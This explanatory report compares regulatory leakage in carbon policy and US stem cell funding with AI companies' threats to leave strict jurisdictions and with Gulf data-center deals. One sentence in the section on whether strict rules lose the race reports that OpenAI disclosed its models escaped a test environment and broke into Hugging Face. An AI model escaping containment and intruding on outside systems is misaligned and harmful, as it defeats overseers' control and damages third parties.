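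## How much activity moves in other fields when only some countries regulate?

Within seven months, growth abroad had probably replaced at least half of the Bitcoin mining that China lost in 2021. Few industries respond that strongly. The best evidence comes from climate policy, where economists have asked for over thirty years whether limiting carbon emissions in some countries moves polluting production to others. Their models predict that, on average, rising emissions elsewhere offset a little over a quarter of the cut, and studies of actual policies mostly find less. This offset, called leakage, tends to be higher for goods such as metals and electricity, which buyers can easily get from another supplier.

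Scientific research is a useful second comparison because factories are a poor guide to work that depends on a few highly skilled people. When the United States limited its funding of embryonic stem cell research in 2001, American output fell sharply relative to other countries' and then recovered much of the loss.

### How carbon leaks across borders

Production can shift to countries with weaker rules, which economists call the competitiveness channel of leakage. A steelmaker that pays a carbon tax, for example, may lose customers to foreign steelmakers or build its next plant abroad.

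Carbon leakage through lower world fuel prices depends on how fuel producers respond to those prices. If they extracted the same amount at any price, other countries would eventually burn all the fuel that the country with the carbon tax saved, and leakage would be 100 percent. If a slight fall in price made them cut production by the amount saved, this kind of leakage would almost disappear.

Böhringer and Rosendahl show in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* that the two channels reinforce each other. Cheap fuel, for instance, gives foreign factories a further cost advantage. Bitcoin issues new coins on a fixed schedule, which resembles the case of fixed fuel production. This is one reason to expect unusually high leakage from a mining ban.

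Leakage can also be negative, meaning that regulation in one place reduces emissions elsewhere. A carbon price gives companies a reason to develop cleaner technology, which factories in other countries may then adopt. Japanese companies covered by carbon markets in Tokyo and neighboring Saitama cut emissions even at their sites outside the two schemes, according to research cited in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review published in February 2026.

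### What economic models predict

Economists estimate leakage before a policy takes effect by simulating the world economy with and without the policy and comparing emissions abroad. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) summarizes earlier simulations of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Most of those simulations estimated leakage between 5 and 40 percent, but one estimated 130 percent, which would mean the treaty increased world emissions.

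The 2026 review covers emissions trading systems, in which a government caps total emissions and companies buy and sell permits. Across 25 modeling studies, estimated leakage ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent.

Much of this spread comes from the models' assumptions, such as how readily buyers switch from domestic to foreign goods. Whole-economy models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower models did, many of which covered only energy or a few polluting industries. The whole-economy models are complicated enough that *A Model of the Model* (Karney, Fullerton and Baylis, 2025) builds simpler ones to explain the results of three of them.

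Estimated leakage fell by almost 5 percentage points for every additional 10 percent of world emissions that a policy covered. In one simulation, leakage through the competitiveness channel dropped from 28 to 3 percent when China joined the EU's efforts. Governments can also try to reduce leakage by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. *The role of border carbon adjustment in unilateral climate policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compares several models to examine this option.

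### What happened after Kyoto and in the EU carbon market

The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for 37 industrialized countries and the EU. China and India had no targets, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Many countries with targets traded heavily with countries that had none, and Aichele and Felbermayr used this difference to test for leakage. They estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in producing goods traded among 40 countries in 12 industries between 1995 and 2007.

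Most countries with targets ratified the treaty between 2001 and 2003. From the years just before that period to the years just after, the carbon in an average country's imports from a given partner grew by about 28 percent if only the importer had a target, 15 percent if both countries or neither had one, and roughly 1 percent if only the exporter did.

Leakage would produce this pattern, but so could other changes. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled for anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a recession. They concluded that a country's target raised the carbon in its imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent. Another statistical method gave an estimate of only 2 percent. The estimate was 3 percent when they left out China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the formerly communist countries of Eastern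 Europe.

Felbermayr (2018) reports that the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions inside the countries with targets but did not change their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes, including imports. Taken literally, this means that emissions from imports rose enough to cancel the entire domestic cut. But footprints are hard to measure, so the data may have been too noisy to show a modest reduction.

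By contrast, *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage from the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005. The study combined world trade data with official records from the market to test whether four measures of the policy's strictness were related to changes in trade, measured both in money and in carbon. In preliminary results from the same project, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, carbon costs ranged from 0.1 to 50 percent of a product's price, but imports had not grown faster in the industries with higher carbon costs.

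*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025), a paper for the OECD, has the broadest estimate from observed data. They calculated a leakage rate for each of 14 manufacturing industries in each of 49 countries, using data from 2000 to 2020. The median was about 3 percent and the average 14 percent, because a minority of cases had high leakage. Rates were highest in small, open economies and in industries such as basic metals.

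| Evidence | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 modeling studies of emissions trading | Leakage rate | −8% to 90%, average 27% |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1995–2007 | Extra carbon in imports from countries without targets | 2% to 8% |
| EU carbon market | Effect of carbon costs on trade | None found |
| Climate policies in 49 countries, 2000–2020 | Leakage rate through trade in manufactured goods | Median 3%, average 14% |

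### Why the estimates disagree

The Kyoto estimate is the percentage increase in the carbon dioxide emitted to make a country's imports. A leakage rate divides that increase, in tonnes, by the cut in domestic emissions, so the estimate can't be compared directly with the OECD median, even though the two numbers are close. Suppose a country's imports took 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to make, and its target raises that by 8 percent, or 8 million tonnes. If the target also cuts domestic emissions by 40 million tonnes, leakage is 20 percent. If it cuts them by only 10 million, leakage is 80 percent. Aichele and Felbermayr did not have a reliable estimate of the domestic cut, so they could not calculate the rate.

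The EU result may reflect the weakness of the early carbon market more than how firms respond to strict rules. In most of the years studied, the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free. Companies whose products fall under the EU's new border charge will gradually lose their free permits between 2026 and 2034, according to Science Media Center (2025). Newer data also weaken the finding of no leakage somewhat. One study in the 2026 review, by Wang and Kuusi, used recent figures on the carbon in imports and found a small amount of leakage.

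Trade studies also miss most leakage through fuel markets. When a fall in European demand lowers the world price of coal, coal gets cheaper everywhere, including in the countries researchers use for comparison. Models can include this effect, which is one reason their estimates may be higher. But many models assume companies cannot move capital between countries, so they leave out new factories built abroad.

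The observed rates therefore probably underestimate total leakage, but they are still far below the leakage the Bitcoin ban caused. For most manufacturing, when a country acted alone, most of its emission cuts seem not to have been offset by increases elsewhere.

### Pollution havens and footloose industries

Carbon leakage is one case of a wider concern, known as the pollution haven hypothesis, that polluting industries will move to countries with weak environmental rules. Economists distinguish this from a weaker pollution haven effect, in which stricter rules shift some trade or investment but wages, transport and other costs may still matter more. Aichele and Felbermayr write that earlier research generally supports the weaker effect, for both trade and where firms locate.

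In carbon markets, the clearest signs of activity moving are in new investment. The 2026 review combined four studies and found that emissions trading led companies to invest more outside the regulated area. French and German companies did this most in industries that trade heavily and in those that can move easily because they have little money tied up in buildings and machinery. One study of investment under the EU carbon market found only a small overall shift.

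Moving emissions between existing sites seems to be rarer. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the EU carbon market had changed where multinationals emitted carbon. These companies already had sites on both sides of the border, so they could have shifted production without building new ones. The 2026 review reports that the study found no significant shift. In China's regional pilot markets, however, regulated firms transferred emissions to sister companies elsewhere in the country.

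A factory that cannot move may still lose business to foreign competitors, so fixed plant protects a country more from relocation than from imports. Steelworks are expensive and stay in place for decades, yet the Kyoto study found some of its largest increases in imported carbon in basic metals. Customers could buy foreign steel even though no European steelworks had moved.

Electricity is a case where neither obstacle exists. Some northeastern American states put a carbon price on their power plants while neighboring states did not, and power lines already connected them. Power companies in the regulated states bought more electricity from gas plants across the border. Leakage was 45 percent in one model of a similar policy in California. Total emissions can still fall when gas power from a neighboring state replaces coal power at home, because gas plants emit less carbon dioxide for the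 same amount of electricity.

### When the United States limited stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin was the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos, which many Americans opposed. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on existing cell lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still use private or state money. Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden were more permissive, while Germany, Italy and several others were stricter in some respects.

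In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured how this affected the American share of the field. They took 16 important papers published before the policy and counted how often scientists in the United States and elsewhere cited them each year until 2007. For comparison, they did the same with 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had also pioneered that field in 1998, but the government had not restricted it.

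American stem cell output in 2002 and 2003, relative to the rest of the world, was 59 percent lower than the comparison predicted. The gap averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 it was about 21 percent, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The yearly estimates are noisy, and the one for 1999, before the policy, was 36 percent below the prediction.

The change is smaller in the unadjusted numbers. Among the nine countries with the most papers citing the core stem cell work, the American share of these papers fell from about 50 percent through 2001 to 44 percent afterward. In RNA interference, the American share fell from 59 to 56 percent. Israel's share of the stem cell papers rose from 5 to 9 percent, but Israeli scientists had been among the field's founders, and their share might have grown anyway.

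The study compares American output with foreign output, so any research that moved abroad would count twice, as a loss in the United States and a gain elsewhere. The 59 percent gap therefore does not mean that 59 percent of American research moved. Furman and colleagues also found no statistically significant growth in the field, relative to RNA interference, that would offset the American decline, so some of the missing research may never have been done anywhere.

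American scientists found ways around the limits without emigrating. The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, helped by private donors. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million by 2006, and kept the restricted work in laboratories separate from those with federal funding. Other American institutions recovered less. State programs probably did not start the rebound, because their first grants came only in December 2005.

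American scientists could also stay at home and work with colleagues in countries with looser rules, where some of the laboratory work could be done. The number of papers written jointly by American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy after that, while the number by Americans alone fell much further.

It is unclear how many scientists left, because Furman and colleagues tracked papers rather than careers. Others stayed but did less work in the field, including Fred Gage, a prominent researcher at the Salk Institute in San Diego, who said "I'm limiting my effort in this field", according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. Raising private money and running a separate laboratory took resources away from other work.

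The policy was much milder than a ban. Federal money remained available for research on the older cell lines, and a well-funded laboratory could do everything else with private money. A ban on all such research would have stopped the privately funded work at Harvard and given its scientists a much stronger reason to leave.

### What makes high leakage more likely

Four traits help explain why the response was so much stronger in some fields than in others, and Bitcoin mining had all of them. Leakage tends to be high when moving is cheap, when the rule creates a large cost gap between countries, when suppliers everywhere sell much the same product, and when that product is easy to trade.

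| | Cost of moving | Cost gap created by the rule | Uniform product? | Easy to trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining in China | Low, since containers of machines can be shipped | Very large, since mining was banned | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity in American carbon markets | None, if plants across the border have spare capacity | Moderate | Yes | Yes, where power lines exist |
| Steel in the EU carbon market | High | Small while most permits were free | Largely | Yes, but heavy to ship |
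| Stem cell research in the United States | High for staff and laboratories | Moderate, since private money was allowed | No | Results yes, laboratory skills less so |

There is fairly good evidence that more activity moves when products are uniform. In the Kyoto study, the carbon emitted in making imports rose most in industries that emit a lot or whose products differ little between suppliers, such as metals and paper. The studies of French and German investment support the view that activity also moves more when moving costs are low and trade is easy.

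The effect of the cost gap is less clear. The 2026 review found almost no relationship between carbon prices and leakage in models, although higher prices should cause more leakage if the cost gap were decisive. Investment also moved away from China's pilot markets within four years, even though the carbon price there averaged only about $5 a tonne. This may be because companies respond to the rules they expect as well as to the current price. A low price also matters more to a firm that uses a lot of energy and makes little profit on each sale, so the gap is best judged against the firm's profits.

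## Do AI companies leave when rules tighten?

No leading AI developer appears to have moved its research or training to another country because of an AI law, though AI companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. Since 2023, several have kept products out of markets with strict rules for weeks or months, and OpenAI has paused a data-center project in Britain.

Threats to leave can still matter. A government that believes one may weaken its rule, and then the company has no reason to go.

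### What "leaving" can mean

When a company withholds a product from a country with strict rules, customers there can't use it, but the company keeps developing its models where it did before, so almost no computing moves. A company can withhold a product overnight and restore it just as quickly.

A company can also move its headquarters or its staff. A headquarters is easy to move, and often little else moves with it. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, then opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto in 2023. Small companies sometimes move their staff as well. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents using other companies' models, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, after American limits on investment in Chinese AI had brought scrutiny to one of its backers.

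Computing itself moves to another country only when a company trains or runs its models there. The leakage rate measures this movement, which is hard to observe because developers seldom disclose where they train.

### OpenAI's threat to leave the EU

On 24 May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would comply if it could, "and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He also said there were "technical limits to what's possible". He objected mainly to wording that might have put general-purpose models such as GPT-4 in the law's "high risk" category, which carries extra safety requirements.

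Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to an AFP story in Malay Mail. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) quotes him telling Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May, two days after the threat, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) attributes the reversal to the backlash.

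OpenAI got much of what it wanted. In June the European Parliament approved a version of the law that no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Developers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data, would instead have fewer duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material.

The threat probably did not cause this change. Time obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied for it since June 2022, when three employees met European Commission officials in Brussels. That September, it sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Microsoft and Google had pressed for similar changes. Parliament's lead committees adopted the separate category for foundation models on 11 May 2023, almost two weeks before Altman spoke in London. He told Reuters he had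 heard the draft would be "pulled back".

The final law, passed in 2024, still regulates general-purpose models and requires developers of the most powerful ones to test them and report serious incidents. OpenAI stayed in the EU, opened offices in cities including Dublin and Paris, and in July 2025 signed the voluntary code that explains how developers can comply. The offices show that it wanted European customers and staff, but they are little evidence of where it trains its models.

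### What companies did in later disputes

The table lists the other main episodes since 2023. It covers privacy orders, export controls and other restrictions as well as AI safety laws.

| Company and place | Rule | Threat or action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Italy, March 2023 | Order to stop processing Italians' data | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy | Restored it after four weeks with new privacy notices, an opt-out from training and age checks |
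| Apple, EU, June 2024 | Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open up to competitors | Held back AI features on iPhones | Released them in March 2025 |
| Meta, EU, July 2024 | Privacy law and what Meta called unpredictable regulation | Withheld Llama models that can interpret images | Launched its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025, but still denied EU firms a license for Llama 4 that April |
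| AI developers, California, 2024 | SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models | Warned that companies and engineers would leave | Governor vetoed the bill |
| OpenAI, California, September 2025 | State review of its restructuring | Executives reportedly discussed leaving | State did not object; OpenAI stayed |
| AI developers, California, 2026 | SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports | No prominent threat | No known departure |
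| AI developers, New York, 2025 | RAISE Act, with similar duties from January 2027 | Critics warned that developers might withhold models | Governor signed a weaker version |
| OpenAI, Britain, April 2026 | Unspecified regulation, probably copyright | Paused a data-center project | OpenAI gave no date for a restart |
| Anthropic, United States, June 2026 | Order barring foreigners from two models | Suspended access | Government lifted the order; Anthropic stayed |

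Apple's case is the clearest evidence that a rule caused a delay. The Digital Markets Act covered the iPhone but not the Mac, and Europeans who set their Macs to American English could use the same AI features months earlier than on their iPhones. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because Apple did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish until the spring of 2025.

OpenAI's withdrawal from Italy was less voluntary, since the regulator had ordered it to stop handling Italians' data. OpenAI then changed the product rather than leave the country permanently.

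Since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, at least one developer, Anthropic, has asked the state for more regulation. It wants California to be able to seek court orders against seriously dangerous models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). But SB 53's duties are light, so companies' response to it doesn't show how they would respond to a costly law.

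The American order of June 2026 was much harsher. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US national, including foreign employees of American companies, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). An Austrian minister suggested that the EU could host the company, offering "legal certainty, market access, capital", but did not explain how (Reuters, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*). Anthropic stayed in the United States, and the government lifted the order after less than three weeks. Bove called the result "a fragile truce" (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

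Three weeks is too short to plan a move to another country. Moving might also have been impossible because the order was an export control, so taking the models abroad could have required the government's permission.

### When a threat to leave is credible

A threat to leave is credible if leaving would cost the company less than complying and the regulator believes this. If complying with a rule would cost a company $100 million a year and leaving would cost it $300 million a year in lost sales, the company will comply, even if it threatened to leave. But the regulator rarely knows either cost, and the company has a reason to exaggerate the cost of complying and understate the cost of leaving.

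A company also has little reason to leave unless leaving frees it from the rule. The AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, so OpenAI could not have escaped it by training in another country. It would have had to give up a market of about 450 million people, so Breton could easily dismiss Altman's threat. The threat would have been more credible if OpenAI had been unable to comply however much it spent, as Altman's remark about technical limits implied.

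Regulators may weaken a rule when a large employer threatens to leave, even if they think it probably won't. Suppose a strict rule is worth $50 million to a state, and losing the company would cost the state $1 billion. If weakening the rule would certainly keep the company, the state can expect to gain by weakening it whenever it thinks the chance that the company would otherwise leave is above 5 percent.

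Companies are most likely to carry out a threat when they would lose little by doing so. A company that delays a product loses some sales but can still launch later, which is consistent with what companies have done in Europe. Canceling a planned data center is also fairly cheap if construction hasn't started. Moving a research laboratory is harder because the company has to persuade hundreds of specialists to relocate, and some would join a competitor instead.

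### Did threats weaken any rules?

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters.

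Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, mainly, he said, because it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. He had also publicly worried about a chilling effect on the industry. The warnings that companies would leave may have contributed to the veto, but so may opposition from investors, academics and members of Congress. A year later, Newsom signed the milder SB 53.

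OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 looks more like a negotiation. The company began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional corporation. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, could have challenged the plan. SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) cites a September Wall Street Journal report that executives had discussed relocating as a "last-ditch" option. A $19 billion funding deal was at risk. OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

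Seven weeks later the state agreed not to object. OpenAI's first commitment in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. The company must also give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move them.

That doesn't prove the state gave in to a threat. The state also won safety commitments, including the power of a nonprofit board committee to halt a model's release. Altman wrote afterward that he had told the attorney general OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Moving might not have ended the state's authority, since California law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that hold charitable assets in California. Critics still think the state settled for too little. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked the attorney general to revisit the deal, according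 to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

Fear of losing investment can delay a rule even if no company threatens to leave. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the example of Britain. British ministers put off a comprehensive AI bill partly because they worried that overly prescriptive rules might deter investors.

But governments also soften AI rules when companies have little power to leave. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, though Chinese developers could hardly threaten to leave their home market. New York cut the RAISE Act's maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million, although few leading developers are based there. Both governments wanted the industry to grow, and New York also wanted its law to match California's. So California would probably have made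 some of its concessions even if no company had talked of leaving.

### British copyright and Stargate UK

Companies copy enormous amounts of text and images to train AI models, and much of this material is under copyright. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the British government consulted on whether to allow this copying. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the four options: leaving the law alone, always requiring licenses, creating a broad exception for data mining, or creating an exception that rights holders could opt out of. The government initially preferred the opt-out, while OpenAI wanted the broad exception.

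In its consultation response, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI warned the British government that complex requirements would push training abroad, because companies choose where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It said researchers would follow, because talent gathers where training takes place. It also said developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more sensitive disclosures than other countries did.

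The argument about training is plausible in principle. Copyright law is territorial, so a developer can avoid British restrictions by copying the works in another country and still sell the finished model in Britain. The company loses much less by leaving than it would under the AI Act, because it keeps its customers. OpenAI opposed extending British copyright law to models trained abroad, a change that would have removed this advantage.

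Yet copyright does not seem to decide where the largest models are trained. Japan has had a broad copyright exception that covers AI training since 2019, and Singapore has one too, but most frontier training still takes place in the United States and China. American developers kept training at home while authors and publishers sued them there for it. OpenAI credited American copyright exceptions for its decision to invest in the United States. But it also had its headquarters and most of its staff there, and the country had far more computing than other countries.

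After protests from musicians and other artists, the British government backed away from the opt-out but did not adopt OpenAI's preferred option. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-center project in north-east England that it had announced seven months earlier. The company said it would proceed when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

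Of these episodes, this one comes closest to displaced computing, but OpenAI had several reasons to pause. Britain's industrial electricity is expensive, and Bloomberg reported that the company was limiting its spending before a stock market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* also suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant, and TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* only infers that it was copyright.

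The project was also small. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that it would have started with 8,000 chips and might have grown to 31,000. Frontier training runs use hundreds of thousands of chips. Even if copyright was the only reason for the pause, Britain lost a modest data center where OpenAI would not have trained its best models.

### Do strict rules lose the race?

Many politicians argue more broadly that a country with strict AI rules will fall behind its rivals even if no company leaves. In September 2026 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives warned that curbing AI too sharply could put China ahead, according to Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026). He was responding to calls for regulation after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face,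 a site where developers share code.

Abiri calls the belief behind such warnings the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow development substantially, and reaching the frontier first makes a country safer overall, and he disputes all three claims.

On the first point, he notes that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing. A country that gave up its safety rules might therefore gain only a few months. But delays also matter more when leads are short, since a rule that slows a country's developers by six months could erase a six-month lead.

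How much rules slow developers depends on how regulators run them. China has required security assessments for generative AI since 2023. The assessments delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months, but most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once developers knew what paperwork to submit. Abiri also notes that the median American review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after Congress introduced fees for companies and fixed deadlines for reviews.

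Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. He also cites British financial start-ups that raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers after completing a supervised testing program, but the program may have attracted companies that were already more promising. He acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive and estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, cost American banks more than $50 billion a year.

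The evidence that strict rules drive companies and researchers away is not strong either. In one survey, 43 percent of British technology founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Many companies that consider moving never do, and those that move may be looking for investors. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labor markets. A founder who leaves Paris for San Francisco because of those problems would probably have left even without the AI Act.

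In March 2025, Anthropic warned the White House that American AI developers might have to relocate overseas if they could not get enough electricity at home, and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. The warning concerned power supply rather than safety laws, and Anthropic asked for faster permits and more power plants.

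## Are the Gulf data-center deals an escape from regulation?

In March 2025, Anthropic warned that power shortages might drive American AI developers abroad. In May, President Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for the largest AI campus outside the United States. That month, Saudi Arabia founded an AI company called Humain, whose building plans are just as large. Both countries are monarchies with plenty of energy and money, so the deals can look like a way for American companies to escape the rules and protests they face at home.

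There is little evidence that companies went to the Gulf to escape regulation. The American government helped arrange the Emirati project and still decides who can import AI chips for it. Little of the announced capacity is running, and Iranian attacks since March 2026 have made the region a riskier place to build.

### Announced, built and running capacity

The planned Emirati campus would have 5 GW of capacity and cover 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus and will operate it with several American companies. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster costing $30 billion. G42's partners are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after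 Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

By December 2026, builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The site was only entering commissioning, when engineers test power and cooling before customers can use it. G42's data-center company, Khazna, was also about to deliver a separate 100 MW center in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026).

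Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. It wants 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Its actual projects are much smaller. In September, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt started building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Humain is also seeking a contractor for a 100 MW center in Riyadh, costing about $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). It plans another 84 MW with Nvidia, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026).

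| | UAE–US campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5,000 MW | Over 6,000 MW by 2034 |
| First phase or nearer target | 1,000 MW | 1,900 MW by 2030 |
| Licensed | No limit in megawatts; named buyers are exempt from chip licenses | No similar exemption |
| Under construction | Part of the remaining 800 MW of the first phase | 100 MW on the Red Sea coast |
| Built but not running | 200 MW | – |
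| Running | None reported | Some systems with AMD chips, since August 2026 |

TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain's AMD systems serve customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia. The country's data centers had a total capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021.

These numbers are small by American standards. If the United States adds 38 GW in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, it will build the equivalent of Abu Dhabi's first 200 MW about every two days, and of the whole 5 GW campus about every seven weeks.

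### Why developers build in the Gulf

Both governments advertise land and abundant energy, which AI developers struggle to find elsewhere. The Emirati campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power. Even there, the energy supply is limited. At full capacity, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

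Investment money may matter more to these deals than electricity. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI funds ever, and state-backed Gulf investors are among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). OpenAI signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi that autumn, while regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

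Humain plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion and will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centers or to employ people in the country. A start-up that moves work to Saudi Arabia on those terms is responding to a subsidy, and might move it even if its home country had no AI rules. But Saudi money is becoming scarcer. The Public Investment Fund wants its companies to rely on it less, so Humain is seeking outside investors and preparing to sell shares to the public.

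Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, so a data center there can respond to them with little delay. That helps a company serve finished models to customers in South Asia, Africa and the Middle East, but it hardly matters for training. Some of the demand also comes from the region itself and would not have gone to an American data center. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the first phase will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

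It is less clear that building in the Gulf is faster. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi were ready about 19 months after the announcement, which is quicker than most data centers but much slower than projects in Johor and at one xAI site. DataVolt hopes to export computing from a $1 billion center at NEOM, a development on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, and is still trying to shorten the center's construction (Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*).

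### Was avoiding rules a motive?

American data-center restrictions probably did not cause the Gulf deals, because they came later. New York's moratorium came 14 months after the Abu Dhabi announcement of May 2025, and the Texas and Oregon freezes came after that. American developers also had few AI safety rules to avoid at the time of the announcement, since California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 and the state had not yet passed SB 53.

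Export controls on AI chips were the American restriction that affected the project most, and the government was loosening them. Two days before the announcement, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a Biden-era rule that would have extended chip licensing to much of the world. The campus resulted from a government decision to allow exports, so it is a poor example of companies evading their government.

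Neither government mentions lighter AI or environmental rules in its public case for the projects. But companies would have little reason to advertise such a motive, and they could present it as a wish for speed. Oracle's permit problems in New Mexico, for example, may delay the company by about two years. A government that owns the builder and wants the project badly could probably settle such problems sooner. Still, Oracle kept the New Mexico site, even though it was already a partner in Abu Dhabi.

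Little of the Gulf's planned capacity seems to have been displaced from the United States by regulation. Most of it would probably have gone ahead without new US restrictions, since Gulf governments were willing to pay for it and American companies wanted Gulf money and customers.

### What the UAE gave in return for chips

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters. The UAE also promised strict measures to keep the technology from reaching others. The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the campus's computing for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, but gives no percentage for American operators. The two governments also promised to improve checks on who rents the computing.

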